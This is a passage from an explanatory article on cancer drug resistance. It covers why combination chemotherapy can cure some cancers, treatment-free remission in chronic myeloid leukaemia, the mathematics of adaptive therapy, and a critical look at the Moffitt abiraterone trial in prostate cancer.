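| Cycles | Average cells left, none resistant | Chance that none is left | Average cells left, 10,000 resistant |
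|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 0 | 10 billion |
| 1 | 100 million | practically 0 | 100 million |
| 3 | 10,000 | practically 0 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 100 | practically 0 | 10,100 |
| 5 | 1 | 37% | 10,001 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 99% | 10,000 |

After three cycles the cancer is far too small for a scan to detect, but it would almost certainly return if treatment stopped. This is one reason doctors keep treating patients who appear to be in complete remission.

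The calculation leaves out growth between cycles. If the surviving cells doubled before each new cycle, the chance that none remained after six cycles would be 73 per cent, and the patient would need a seventh cycle to reach 99 per cent.

The resistant cells matter much more. After six cycles, nearly all the remaining cells are resistant, and further cycles of the same drug will not remove them. They need only 20 doublings to bring the tumour back to its original size.

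### Combining drugs that cells resist in different ways

In the 1950s and 1960s, Law and Frei argued that a second drug could kill the cells that resist the first. Suppose one cell in a million resists drug A, one in a million resists drug B, and the two kinds of resistance are unrelated. Then only one cell in a trillion resists both. A tumour of 10 billion cells would contain about 10,000 cells resistant to A, but there would be only a 1 per cent chance that it contained any cell resistant to both drugs.

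Goldie and Coldman connected this argument to tumour size in 1979. *Mechanisms of Drug Resistance in Veterinary Oncology* sets out their formula, which matches the single-drug calculation for a tumour without cell death.

Goldie and Coldman concluded that doctors should treat early with several drugs together or, if the side effects were too severe, alternate the drugs rapidly so that no resistant group had long to grow. According to *Therapy's Shadow*, a history of research on resistance, these ideas mostly justified what doctors were already doing. *Less efficacy with alternating regimen as adjuvant chemotherapy*, however, reports that alternation gave worse results after eight years in a breast cancer trial. *Optimal treatment and stochastic modeling of heterogeneous tumors* notes that the mathematical case for alternating two treatments assumed they were equally effective. Real drugs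 often differ in effectiveness.

In *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* (2013), Bozic and colleagues calculated how much a second drug should help. They took growth rates from melanoma patients on vemurafenib and assumed that 50 different mutations could each make a cell resistant to a typical targeted drug. Let *μ* be the average share of a tumour's cells that carry any particular mutation. A tumour of *M* cells will then have about 50*Mμ* cells resistant to one drug. If no single mutation gives resistance to both drugs, a cell needs two separate mutations to resist both, and about 50 × 50 × *Mμ*² cells will have them. If one mutation does give resistance to both, about *Mμ* cells will have it.

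With their figures, *μ* is about one in 4 million for a tumour of a billion cells.

| Treatment | Average number of fully resistant cells at the start |
|---|---|
| One drug | 12,700 |
| Two drugs, no shared resistance mutation | 0.16 |
| Two drugs, one shared resistance mutation | 250 |

A single shared mutation makes fully resistant cells about 1,600 times as common. Some of these cells will die out by chance, so the tumour is not certain to return. There is a 37 per cent chance that no lasting line with the shared mutation arose before treatment and a 72 per cent chance that none arises during it. Multiplying the two gives a 26 per cent chance of eradicating the tumour. Without a shared mutation, the chance is over 99 per cent.

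The model also predicts that treatment will always fail if doctors give the first drug alone and wait for a relapse before switching to the second, even when no single mutation makes a cell resistant to both drugs. The returned tumour has a billion cells that resist the first drug, and each needs only one more mutation to resist the second.

Patients with advanced cancer usually have more than a billion cancer cells, in several tumours. Bozic and colleagues measured the total in 22 patients with pancreatic, bowel or skin cancer and calculated how likely treatment was to fail.

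| Treatment | Chance of failure in the patient with least cancer | In the patient with most cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 100% | 100% |
| Two drugs, one shared mutation | 68% | 100% |
| Two drugs, no shared mutation | 0.1% | 28% |

These are predictions for hypothetical drugs, and they leave out persister cells. Many real pairs of drugs may also be unable to achieve the result in the last row. The MEK1 mutation in the melanoma patient described at the start protected cells against both drugs that block BRAF and drugs that block MEK, so combining the two would not have given the full benefit. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, *Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy* predicted no further benefit from a third drug. Bozic and colleagues attribute this to cross-resistance, where one mutation protects against several drugs.

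Another model suggests that giving drugs in turn can work better than combining them when cross-resistance is strong. In *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, combination treatment allowed cross-resistant cells to increase faster than sequential treatment did. In an earlier version of that model, combination treatment was better at most doses when there was no cross-resistance. Both versions switch drugs at the best moment, whereas Bozic and colleagues' model switches them only after a relapse, when the tumour is large again.

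### How R-CHOP cures lymphoma

Palmer, Chidley and Sorger tested the theory on R-CHOP, which often cures diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune cells that make antibodies. R-CHOP consists of the antibody rituximab, three chemotherapy drugs (cyclophosphamide, doxorubicin and vincristine) and the steroid prednisone. Patients usually receive it every two or three weeks for six to eight cycles, according to *Ultrasensitive response explains the benefit of combination chemotherapy despite drug antagonism*.

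Synergy between the drugs could have explained the cures, but Palmer and colleagues found no significant synergy in lymphoma cells. Drugs are synergistic when together they kill more cells than their separate effects predict. If two drugs each leave 10 per cent of cells alive and act independently, 1 per cent should survive both, and synergy would leave fewer. The researchers tested every pair of the five drugs at many doses in one cell line, and every larger combination in three lines. Cyclophosphamide and doxorubicin made vincristine less effective, probably because they stopped cells from reaching the stage of division at which vincristine kills them.

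They then measured cross-resistance. They gave lymphoma cells random mutations, labelled a million of them with DNA barcodes and tested their descendants against each drug separately. Prednisone's active form did not kill these cells, so the main test covered the other four drugs.

| Number of drugs resisted | Families, out of a million |
|---|---|
| One particular drug | 2,000 to 13,000 |
| Both drugs of a particular pair | 30 to 300 |
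| All three of a particular trio | 1 to 10 |
| All four | None |

Cross-resistance averaged 0.016 on a scale from 0 (only the overlap expected by chance) to 1 (complete overlap). Palmer and colleagues also looked for single genes that could protect cells from several drugs, and found four that each protected leukaemia cells from all three chemotherapy drugs when made more active. Two are linked to the production of glutathione, a substance that helps cells withstand many poisons. Mutations that protect against all three drugs could defeat the combination, but they were rare.

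With so little cross-resistance, the share of cells that survives all the drugs can be found by multiplying the shares that survive each one. If each of the five drugs killed 99 per cent of a patient's cancer cells over the whole course, one cell in 10 billion would survive them all. Five cycles in the first calculation gave the same result, which means a 37 per cent chance that none of 10 billion cells would survive. If one drug had no effect in a patient, about 100 cells would remain. This could explain why R-CHOP cures some patients and not others. It also fits the treatment's history, since three of the drugs cured some patients, four cured more, and adding rituximab cured still more.

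The experiments used cells in culture, so they could not show everything that rituximab and prednisone do in a patient. Adding more drugs is also not enough by itself. An earlier seven-drug regimen did no better than the four-drug regimen without rituximab, perhaps because overlapping side effects forced doctors to lower the doses.

### When a combination only improves the odds for each patient

A drug combination can also improve a trial's results even if it kills no more cells in each patient than the better drug for that patient would have killed alone. Different patients respond to different drugs, so a patient who takes two has two chances of receiving one that works. Palmer and Sorger (2017) call this independent drug action in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability without Drug Additivity*.

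In a melanoma trial, tumours shrank by at least 30 per cent in 24 per cent of patients on ipilimumab and 54 per cent of those on nivolumab. Both drugs act through the immune system. If response to one drug were unrelated to response to the other, 1 − (0.76 × 0.46), or 65 per cent, of patients would respond to at least one. That matches the response rate for the combination in the trial.

In practice, a patient's responses to different drugs are usually somewhat related. Palmer and Sorger estimated how closely, using experiments in which other researchers had grown pieces of the same patient's tumour in many mice and given the mice different drugs. They then simulated trials by giving each imaginary patient the better of two single-drug results. The simulations matched the results of most of the combinations they examined in several cancers. In about a third, patients did better than predicted,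 so the drugs must have helped each other or added to each other's effect. A weakness of the method is that no ordinary trial can measure how the same person would have responded to each drug alone.

Later work gives more weight to additive effects. In *Additivity, Not Synergy, Underlies the Efficacy of Current Combination Regimens*, Schlachter, Miller and colleagues (2026) found them in successful immunotherapy combinations for bladder and other urinary tract cancers, though the chemotherapy drug carboplatin added less than expected.

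Independent action cannot explain most cures. Under independent action, each patient benefits only from the drug that works better for them, so two drugs that cure no one alone would cure no one together. Palmer and Sorger note that single drugs cure few or no patients with the curable blood cancers, whereas combinations cure up to 80 per cent. These combinations must kill cells that would have survived any one of the drugs. A longer time to progression, as in the trials that added chemotherapy to osimertinib, is weaker evidence that a combination kills such cells, because independent action could also produce it.

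### Other reasons for cures

Some cancers may be curable partly because their cells die easily. Cisplatin gets most of the credit for curing testicular cancer, which suggests that combining drugs doesn't fully explain the cures. These cancers usually have a working *TP53* gene, so DNA damage can still trigger cell death. If each cycle killed 99.9 per cent of cells instead of 99 per cent, four cycles would achieve what otherwise takes six. *From Germ Cell Histogenesis to Precision Risk Stratification* lists changes to *TP53*, and to a gene that restrains its protein, among those linked to cisplatin resistance. This supports the cell-death explanation, although doctors cannot yet use these changes to choose treatment.

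**Low diversity.** Childhood leukaemias tend to have fewer mutations than adult cancers, so they may contain fewer resistant cells. But a count of common mutations is a poor guide to the number of resistant cells when these make up only one in a million. The number of cells able to keep the cancer going probably matters more. In Bozic and colleagues' model, if only 0.1 per cent of cells can do this, resistance is about a thousandth as likely as if all of them can. They suggest this helps explain why imatinib works so well in chronic myeloid leukaemia. In solid tumours the share of such cells seems to be higher, usually above 5 per cent.

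**Early treatment.** To avoid resistance to a single drug, doctors would have to find the tumour when it was tiny. If there are 50 possible resistance mutations and each arises once in a billion divisions, a tumour of about 14 million cells has an even chance of containing no lasting line of resistant cells. Such a tumour is about 3 millimetres across, roughly the smallest that a CT scan can find. Early treatment also cannot explain why doctors can cure testicular cancer that has already spread.

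**Surgery.** Surgery removes both sensitive and resistant cells. If an operation took out all but a million of the 10 billion cells in the first calculation, and the 10,000 resistant cells were evenly scattered, an average of one resistant cell would remain. There would be a 37 per cent chance that none remained, in which case chemotherapy could kill the rest of the cancer. Goldie and Coldman's theory supported following such surgery quickly with drugs. In practice, related cells lie close together, so the remaining million could include many resistant cells or none.

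**Clearance by the immune system.** If immune cells could destroy the last 100 cancer cells, four cycles would usually be enough in the first calculation. Palmer and colleagues say it is still unknown whether chemotherapy has to kill every cell. They point out that R-CHOP often works in people with AIDS-related lymphoma. The part of the immune system that HIV damages therefore does not seem essential for these cures, though other immune cells may still help.

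### Stopping treatment in chronic myeloid leukaemia

Some people with chronic myeloid leukaemia can stop taking their leukaemia drugs and stay well, although doctors have not shown that the disease is gone. Imatinib and similar drugs block BCR::ABL1, the abnormal protein that drives the disease. Doctors measure how much of the RNA that encodes this protein is in the blood, as a percentage of a standard level for untreated patients.

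EURO-SKI, the largest trial of stopping the drugs, accepted patients who had taken them for at least three years and whose level had been at or below 0.01 per cent for at least one year. *Comprehensive molecular characterization of treatment-free remission and molecular relapse* reports that the trial counted patients as in treatment-free remission while their level stayed at or below 0.1 per cent. If the level tracks the number of cells, a patient who started with a trillion leukaemia cells could meet this definition with about a billion left.

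According to *Treatment-Free Remission in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia and New Approaches*, 61 per cent of patients were still in remission six months after stopping treatment, 50 per cent after two years and 49 per cent after three. Later relapses were less common. *Molecular status 36 months after TKI discontinuation in CML is highly predictive* reports on 111 patients who were still in remission at three years. Researchers followed them for up to six years after they stopped treatment, and twelve lost their remission.

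Most relapses after stopping treatment do not come from drug resistance. In the ENESTfreedom trial, 190 patients stopped taking nilotinib, and 84 were still in remission after 192 weeks. *Current Strategies and Future Directions to Achieve Deep Molecular Response* reports that 90 of the 91 who restarted the drug got back to 0.1 per cent or below. Their leukaemia had survived years of treatment but was still sensitive to the drug when it began to grow again.

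It is less clear why the other half do not relapse. The drugs may have killed every leukaemia cell that could restart the disease, or a few such cells may have survived treatment and then died out by chance. The immune system may also keep the remaining cells from causing a relapse. A low or undetectable level of leukaemia in the blood is consistent with all of these explanations.

The success rate applies only to people who had already responded very well to treatment. Chen and Gale (2023), in *Response to Pfirrmann et al.'s comment on How should we interpret conclusions*, argue that for every person eligible for EURO-SKI, another might never have responded well enough to enter. If so, only about a quarter of all patients could stop treatment and stay in remission for three years.

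## When would containing a tumour work better than trying to destroy it?

When doctors cannot cure a cancer, how long the patient lives depends largely on how fast the resistant cells multiply. The drug does not slow those cells, but the drug-sensitive cells may, because all the cells in a tumour compete for the same space and nutrients. If so, killing the sensitive cells lets the resistant ones grow faster, an effect called competitive release.

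*In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols* notes that heavy spraying has the same effect on pesticide-resistant pests. Robert Gatenby, who models cancer mathematically at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, compares treatment to farming in an interview quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *Applying evolutionary principles to cancer treatment*. He describes a farmer who sprays three quarters of a field and leaves the rest. Sensitive pests survive in the unsprayed quarter, then spread back across the field and keep resistant ones from taking over.

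### Gatenby's proposal and the on-off rule

Doctors usually treat advanced cancer with the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose that patients can bear. In *Adaptive Therapy*, Gatenby, Silva and colleagues (2009) proposed continually adjusting the treatment to keep the tumour at a stable size, leaving enough drug-sensitive cells to hold back the resistant ones. This prolonged survival in their computer simulations, and they tested its feasibility in mice.

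*A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy* distinguishes two versions, one that raises and lowers the dose and one that skips doses. Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Optimal Treatment Timing for Adaptive Therapy*, set out the usual rule for skipping doses:

1. Measure the tumour before treatment.
2. Give the full dose until the tumour has shrunk to half that size.
3. Stop the drug and let the tumour grow. Most of the growth comes from sensitive cells, which compete with the resistant ones.
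4. Resume the full dose when the tumour is back to its starting size.
5. Repeat until the tumour is 20 per cent larger than at the start, which counts as progression.

The length of each treatment break depends on how fast the patient's tumour regrows. Older trials of "intermittent therapy" also had breaks, but patients first took the full dose for seven or eight months. According to *Adaptive cancer therapy* (Valcz, Gatenby and colleagues, 2025), this removed most of the sensitive cells needed to compete with resistant ones.

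Doctors can change the treatment only when they see the patient, and a tumour may outgrow the limit between visits while it is still sensitive to the drug. With Gallagher and colleagues' figures, the on-off rule requires a visit at least every 40 days. Resuming treatment at a larger tumour size controls the tumour for longer in their model but requires more frequent visits.

### A tumour with limited room

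A simple model shows how much time containment could gain. Suppose a tumour has a capacity *K*, the number of cells at which it would stop growing. Resistant cells, *R*, grow at the rate

*rR*(1 − total/*K*),

where *r* is their growth rate with unlimited room and the total includes sensitive cells. There are 0.00001*K* resistant cells at the start, and treatment has failed when they reach 0.5*K*.

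If a drug removes every sensitive cell at once, the resistant cells can grow into the whole space. The ratio *R*/(*K* − *R*) then grows exponentially at rate *r*, and it has to rise from about 0.00001 to 1. That takes ln(100,000)/*r*, or about 11.5/*r*.

If doctors instead hold the total at half of capacity, the resistant cells grow at only half their full rate. They have to multiply 50,000-fold, which takes ln(50,000)/(0.5*r*), or 21.6/*r*.

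Holding the total at a tenth of capacity gains much less time. The resistant cells grow at 90 per cent of their full rate and fill that tenth after 10.2/*r*. No sensitive cells remain by then, and the resistant cells need another 2.2/*r* to reach half of capacity.

The last column assumes that resistant cells with unlimited room would double every 30 days.

| Treatment | Time until failure | In days |
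|---|---|---|
| Remove all sensitive cells at once | 11.5/*r* | 498 |
| Hold the tumour at a tenth of capacity | 12.4/*r* | 538 |
| Hold the tumour at half of capacity | 21.6/*r* | 937 |

Containment gives the patient extra time, but they live with a large tumour throughout. If the sensitive cells are removed instead, the tumour stays below a tenth of capacity for the first 403 of the 498 days, and the patient may feel well for much of that time. Containment holds the tumour at half of capacity from the first day, so it is at least five times as large during those 403 days. A tumour that large can press on organs, cause weight loss and shed cells that spread, and the patient might not survive it.

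### How strongly do the cells compete?

In *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment*, Viossat and Noble (2021) looked for results that hold in any reasonable model. They assumed that some cells are completely resistant and that adding sensitive cells never makes the resistant ones grow faster. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, no treatment keeps a tumour below a chosen size for longer than holding it exactly at that size until the sensitive cells run out. Among treatments that eventually eliminate the sensitive cells, removing them all at the start is the worst.

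The proof does not establish how much time containment gains, which depends on how strongly the cells compete. Viossat and Noble's main example uses the Gompertz growth law, in which resistant cells grow at the rate *ρR* ln(*K*/total), where *ρ* sets the overall speed. Growth slows more gradually than in the model above, but the slowing starts while the tumour is still small. Their tumour starts with 10 billion cells, 230,000 of them resistant, and has a capacity *K* of 2 trillion. If all the sensitive cells vanished, the resistant cells would at first grow three times as fast.

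With these figures, the best possible containment keeps the tumour from exceeding its starting size for 340 days, against 186 days if all the sensitive cells die at once. The first model predicts a gain of only about half a per cent for the same tumour, because at one two-hundredth of capacity the cells barely crowd each other. Viossat and Noble cite evidence that the Gompertz law describes tumour growth better, but they say researchers know little about how cells inside a tumour compete. They suggest measuring how much faster resistant cells grow once the sensitive cells are gone.

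They also simulated treatments with a limit on the dose. The table shows how many days each simulated tumour took to exceed its starting size, a "tolerable" size seven times larger, and a lethal size 50 times larger.

| Treatment | Starting size | Tolerable size | Lethal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77 | 226 |
| Maximum tolerated dose | 236 | 314 | 463 |
| On-off, between half and all of the starting size | 317 | 398 | 547 |
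| Containment at the starting size | 318 | 418 | 568 |
| Containment at the tolerable size | 0 | 580 | 767 |

The on-off rule does almost as well as continuous containment in this simulation. Letting the tumour grow before containing it gives the longest survival, but Viossat and Noble recommend first testing containment at the starting size or another fairly small size, because the clinical evidence is limited. Doctors also can't know in advance what tumour size a particular patient can tolerate.

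### Does resistance have to slow a cell's growth?

Resistance can make cells grow more slowly when no drug is present. A cell that pumps a drug out, for example, uses energy on the pumps. Supporters of adaptive therapy have often relied on this slower growth, expecting sensitive cells to outgrow resistant ones during each break in treatment. In one laboratory experiment cited in *In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols*, sensitive breast cancer cells displaced resistant ones within a few generations when researchers grew them together without the drug.

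In both models above, resistant cells would grow as fast as sensitive ones without the drug. Containment still delays the resistant cells, because any neighbouring cell takes up room.

Containment helps more if resistance also puts cells at a disadvantage, but how much more depends on the type of disadvantage. If resistance halves a cell's growth rate under all conditions, treatment takes twice as long to fail under both containment and the aggressive approach. The number of days gained by containment doubles, but the ratio between the two times stays the same. Viossat and Noble found that containment's relative advantage increases if resistant cells are especially poor at competing with sensitive ones.

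Resistant cells may still increase during a break in treatment, even if resistance greatly slows their growth. Suppose a tumour regrows from 5 billion to 10 billion cells, and its million resistant cells grow half as fast as the others. Their share of the tumour falls from 0.02 to 0.014 per cent, but their number rises to 1.4 million. They will also grow during the next round of treatment, so each cycle begins with more of them than the last.

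Containment could work indefinitely only if the sensitive cells made the resistant population shrink. In Viossat and Noble's model, if a fully resistant tumour had the same capacity of 2 trillion cells, each sensitive cell would have to hinder resistant cells about 29 times as much as another resistant cell does. That seems unlikely, so containment would usually delay failure rather than prevent it.

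### Resistant ovarian cancer cells at a disadvantage

In *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer to Achieve Long-Term*, Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025) looked for a fitness disadvantage in cells resistant to platinum drugs. They made resistant cells by growing ovarian cancer cells in cisplatin or carboplatin for several months, then mixed them with sensitive cells in dishes without the drug.

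With plenty of serum, the fluid that supplies nutrients and growth factors, sensitive and resistant cells did not hinder each other, and the resistant cells increased. With a twentieth of the usual serum, sensitive cells grew faster than resistant ones by 0.08 doublings a day, enough to double the ratio of sensitive to resistant cells about every 12 days. The sensitive cells also slowed the resistant ones and caused more of them to die, but the resistant cells had no such effect on the sensitive ones.

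Two other resistant lines from the same original cells also did worse beside sensitive cells. In a pair of sensitive and resistant lines from a different patient's cancer, the two grew about equally well, and competition harmed the rarer one more. That would still favour containment, because resistant cells are usually rare when treatment begins.

Hockings and colleagues also grew mixed tumours in mice without treatment. After 12 weeks, the sensitive cells' share had risen in every tumour.

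The researchers then compared two carboplatin schedules. Standard treatment was three doses, four days apart. Adaptive treatment began with one dose of the same size, followed by weekly doses that depended on how the tumour responded.

| Cells injected | Median survival, standard treatment | Result with adaptive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| All sensitive | 18.75 weeks | Four of five mice survived to the end without tumour growth |
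| 80 per cent sensitive | 11.25 weeks | More than half survived to the end |
| All resistant | 5.75 weeks | Longer survival than standard treatment, but every tumour progressed |

Mice with resistant tumours lived longer without carboplatin (a median of 15.25 weeks) than with the standard course. Hockings and colleagues suggest that the drug may have killed a few sensitive cells left in those tumours, causing competitive release. But each of these groups had only two mice, and the difference was not statistically significant.

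The survival results do not show that competition caused the benefit. Standard treatment ended after three doses while adaptive treatment continued, so every mouse on the adaptive schedule received more carboplatin in total. The extra drug may explain some or all of the benefit, especially in tumours that began with only sensitive cells. The experiments in dishes and untreated mice are better evidence that resistance has a fitness cost, though Hockings and colleagues note that such a cost alone does not guarantee that adaptive therapy will work.

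### When sensitive cells are poor allies

Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026), in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges*, describe what adaptive therapy needs in order to work:

- Resistant cells are already present, and the maximum tolerated dose cannot remove them all.
- Sensitive and resistant cells compete for space or nutrients.
- Treatment does not make sensitive cells drug-tolerant, or the tolerance fades quickly during breaks.
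- Doctors can measure the tumour burden reliably and often.

The drug's effect also has to stop soon after the patient stops taking it, which is harder to achieve with immunotherapy than with chemotherapy or targeted drugs.

Sensitive and resistant cells may compete only weakly, or cells may help each other. Lagache, Salzet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Darwin*, give the example of cells that release a growth factor for blood vessels, which then supply neighbouring cells too. If sensitive cells do this for resistant ones, keeping the sensitive cells alive could speed up the relapse. Competition can also fade during treatment. In one of their models, Gallagher and colleagues assume that sensitive and resistant cells gradually come to rely on different resources.

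Drug tolerance can turn the sensitive cells that adaptive therapy keeps alive into survivors that no longer respond to the drug. Valcz and colleagues, including Gatenby, ask whether such changes could be the therapy's main weakness. Surrounding tissue can shield cancer cells from a drug, and cells can change into a hardier type without a mutation. Some may also receive drug pumps that resistant neighbours release in tiny packages of membrane. In each case the resistant population grows at the expense of the sensitive one.

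Some of the persister cells that Sharma and colleagues described took about 90 doublings to become sensitive again. Under the on-off rule, each break lasts only one doubling of the tumour. Cells may divide several times in that time if many others are dying, but these persisters would probably still be tolerant when treatment resumed.

Containing a tumour keeps sensitive cells alive, and these can mutate into resistant ones. Suppose a tumour of 10 billion cells fills half its capacity, its cells divide every two days, and one division in a billion produces a resistant cell. Keeping the tumour at that size produces about five resistant mutants a day. But the sensitive cells also compete with the resistant cells already there. If those resistant cells would otherwise double every 30 days, competition slows their growth from 2.3 to 1.2 per cent a day. With 200,000 resistant cells, this prevents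 about 2,300 new ones a day, far more than mutation adds. With only 100, it prevents about one a day, so keeping the sensitive cells would do more harm than good. The two effects balance at about 430 resistant cells.

ecancer's *Mathematical analysis of best therapy choice* describes a 2017 analysis by Hansen, Woods and Read, which likewise found that containment would work better in some situations and aggressive treatment in others. Viossat and Noble found that ordinary new mutations made little difference to their results, but their tumour had 230,000 resistant cells at the start. They did not study mutations caused by the treatment itself. They also warn that a large retained tumour might spread, waste the patient's body or produce more aggressive clones.

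### When eradication is the better aim

Doctors should try to destroy a cancer if they have a realistic chance of killing every cell, as they do with many testicular cancers and childhood leukaemias. Containing such a cancer would give it time to produce resistant cells that trying to destroy it might have prevented.

Aggressive treatment can also be better when a cure is out of reach. If resistant cells do not compete with sensitive ones, containment leaves the patient with a larger tumour and gains no time. If they are only partly resistant, a high dose still kills some of them. Viossat and Noble found that, in this case, switching to the maximum tolerated dose before containment fails may work better than containment alone. A patient whose tumour is already causing serious symptoms may need it to shrink quickly, whatever the long-term effect.

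Even a small chance of a cure can outweigh the extra time from containment. In Viossat and Noble's simulation, holding the tumour at its starting size added 105 days of survival compared with giving the maximum tolerated dose. A treatment with a 2 per cent chance of adding 20 years would add 146 days on average. Judged by average survival, containment suits only cancers that doctors are almost certain they cannot cure.

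## What have trials of adaptive therapy shown?

The first trial of adaptive therapy in patients began in 2015 at the Moffitt Cancer Center and enrolled men whose prostate cancer had spread. Most prostate cancers release a protein called PSA into the blood, so doctors can track how much cancer a patient has with a blood test instead of frequent scans.

Treatment for these men usually starts with androgen deprivation, which lowers testosterone and similar hormones. The cancer shrinks but nearly always grows again, and doctors then call it castration-resistant. One cause is that some cancer cells start making their own testosterone. The drug abiraterone blocks an enzyme they need to do this.

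### The Moffitt pilot trial

Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, describe the trial's design and early results. Men could join only if abiraterone had already cut their PSA by at least half and they did not take opioids for cancer pain.

The trial followed the on-off rule, with PSA as the measure of tumour size. Each man stopped abiraterone when his PSA had fallen below half its original level and resumed when it returned to the original level. He had a PSA test about every four weeks and scans every 12 weeks. Cycles lasted from three months to more than a year. Men who had not had their testicles removed stayed on a second drug, such as leuprolide, that kept testosterone low during the breaks.

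The 2017 report covered 11 men who had been in the trial for more than ten months. Scans showed that ten still had their cancer under control, and one had progressed after 11 months. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the median time to progression would be at least 27 months. The men had taken an average of 47 per cent of the standard dose, with a range of 21 to 87 per cent.

*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports on all 17 men whose results could be assessed and compares them with 16 men who had taken abiraterone continuously at the same hospital.

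| Result | Adaptive (17 men) | Continuous (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression on scans | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median overall survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still alive | 7 | 0 |
| Still in the trial without progression | 4 | 0 |

The last four men had been going on and off abiraterone for 53 to 70 months. Men in the adaptive group spent 46 per cent of their time off the drug. The hazard ratio for death was 0.41, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.83. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, but the interval corresponds to about 0.01.

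### Were the two groups alike?

The two groups were not randomized, so the men in them may have differed before treatment. According to the 2017 report, some men in the continuous group had been treated before the trial opened, and others had chosen not to join. Men who volunteer for a trial with monthly visits may be fitter than those who decline.

Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised the early results without presenting new data. The 2017 report omitted the continuous group's blood levels of haemoglobin and two enzymes, lactate dehydrogenase and alkaline phosphatase, which help predict how long men do well on abiraterone. It also compared the 11 men with 546 men in an earlier large trial, whose median time to progression on scans was 16.5 months. That trial enrolled men before their first dose, including some whose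 PSA would hardly fall, whereas the Moffitt trial took only men who had already responded. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a well-run randomised trial showed adaptive treatment was better.

In *Response to Mistry* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), the Moffitt group accepted that both comparisons were imperfect. Their figures showed that the adaptive and continuous groups had similar PSA levels, sites of spread and Gleason scores, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look. All the men had haemoglobin above 10. But doctors had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase in the continuous group, so the two groups could not be compared on that measure.

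Similar averages are only limited evidence that groups of 16 and 17 men were comparable. Even with random assignment, the share of men with a trait that half of all men have would differ between groups of this size by more than 17 percentage points about a third of the time. One of the 2022 paper's reviewers also noted that the sample was too small to adjust for several traits at once.

The continuous group may have done unusually badly. All 16 men had responded to abiraterone, so they should have done better than unselected patients, but their median time to progression was about two months shorter than in the large trial. Zhang and colleagues point out that men in ordinary practice had a median of 13.0 months, and patients in large trials are often healthier than those outside them. The choice of comparison still matters, and the review *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic*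 repeats the comparison of 27 with 16.5 months that Mistry had criticised.

The trial's definition of progression also favoured adaptive treatment. Growth counted as progression only if it happened while a man was taking abiraterone. If a scan showed growth during a break, he restarted the drug and could return to the on-off cycles if his tumours then shrank. Men on continuous treatment had no breaks, so any sufficient growth counted. The size of this advantage depends on how many men had growth during a break.

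This problem does not affect the data on deaths, but survival also depends on what happens after progression. Zhang and colleagues report that some of the adaptive group went on to trials of newer drugs. The survival difference is large enough to justify a randomised trial. However, it is weak evidence that the breaks in treatment themselves lengthened life, because the confidence interval accounts for chance but not for differences between the men in the two groups.

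Another weakness of the interim result is that it left out patient 1004, although it included men with higher patient numbers. If he left the trial before ten months, omitting him made the early figures look better. He appears in the later reports, including the 2022 analysis.

### Did competition between cells control the cancer?

The trial was based on the theory that sensitive cells hold back resistant ones. To test this, Zhang and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the men's PSA measurements. They estimated that a sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells about six times as much as another resistant cell does. They had assumed only twice as much when they designed the trial.

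In their model, resistant cells decline whenever

*αS* + *R* > *K*,

where *S* and *R* are the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, *K* is the tumour's capacity and *α* is the strength of competition. If resistant cells are rare and *α* is 2, sensitive cells must fill more than half of the capacity before the resistant ones decline. If *α* is 6, a sixth is enough. Resistant cells could then nearly disappear after three or four well-timed cycles, which Zhang and colleagues suggest happened in the four men who were still doing well.

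They think many of the other men took abiraterone for too long. The trial required a scan to confirm each response, so some men stayed on the drug for weeks or months after their PSA had halved. In some, PSA fell below a tenth of its starting level. In the simulations, this removed too many sensitive cells. Stopping after a 20 per cent fall in PSA worked better than waiting for a 50 per cent fall. Delays in restarting the drug did little harm.

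This explanation is plausible, but nobody counted the resistant cells. The model estimates their number from PSA, assuming that sensitive and resistant cells release equal amounts. It also assumes that competition is equally strong in every man, which Zhang and colleagues accept is almost certainly wrong. A man whose cancer contained very few resistant cells might do well for years on either schedule.

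The estimated growth rates have a similar weakness. Sensitive cells appeared to grow by 1.56 per cent a day and resistant cells by 0.91 per cent, as expected if resistance slows growth. But the first figure comes from PSA rises before abiraterone, and the second from rises after continuous treatment had failed. The men's health and exposure to the drug differed between those times, so resistance may not explain the whole difference in growth rates.

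In *Mathematical Biomarkers of Adaptive Therapy Outcomes in Prostate Cancer*, Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar model could use a man's first treatment cycle to predict how long he would do well. In 13 men on adaptive abiraterone, the ranking by predicted benefit fairly closely matched the ranking by actual time to progression (correlation 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match). A score from the model also predicted time to progression in 40 men on an older kind of intermittent treatment.

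Such a score might help doctors choose patients or schedules, but a man with a good score could simply have a slow-growing cancer. Neither group included men on continuous treatment, so the study cannot show who benefits from breaks in treatment.

### ANZadapt, a randomised test

The Moffitt group dropped a planned randomised trial because doctors had begun using abiraterone earlier, before the cancer becomes castration-resistant. The group moved to this earlier stage too, with a small study they describe in *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* (Zhang, Gallaher and colleagues, 2022).

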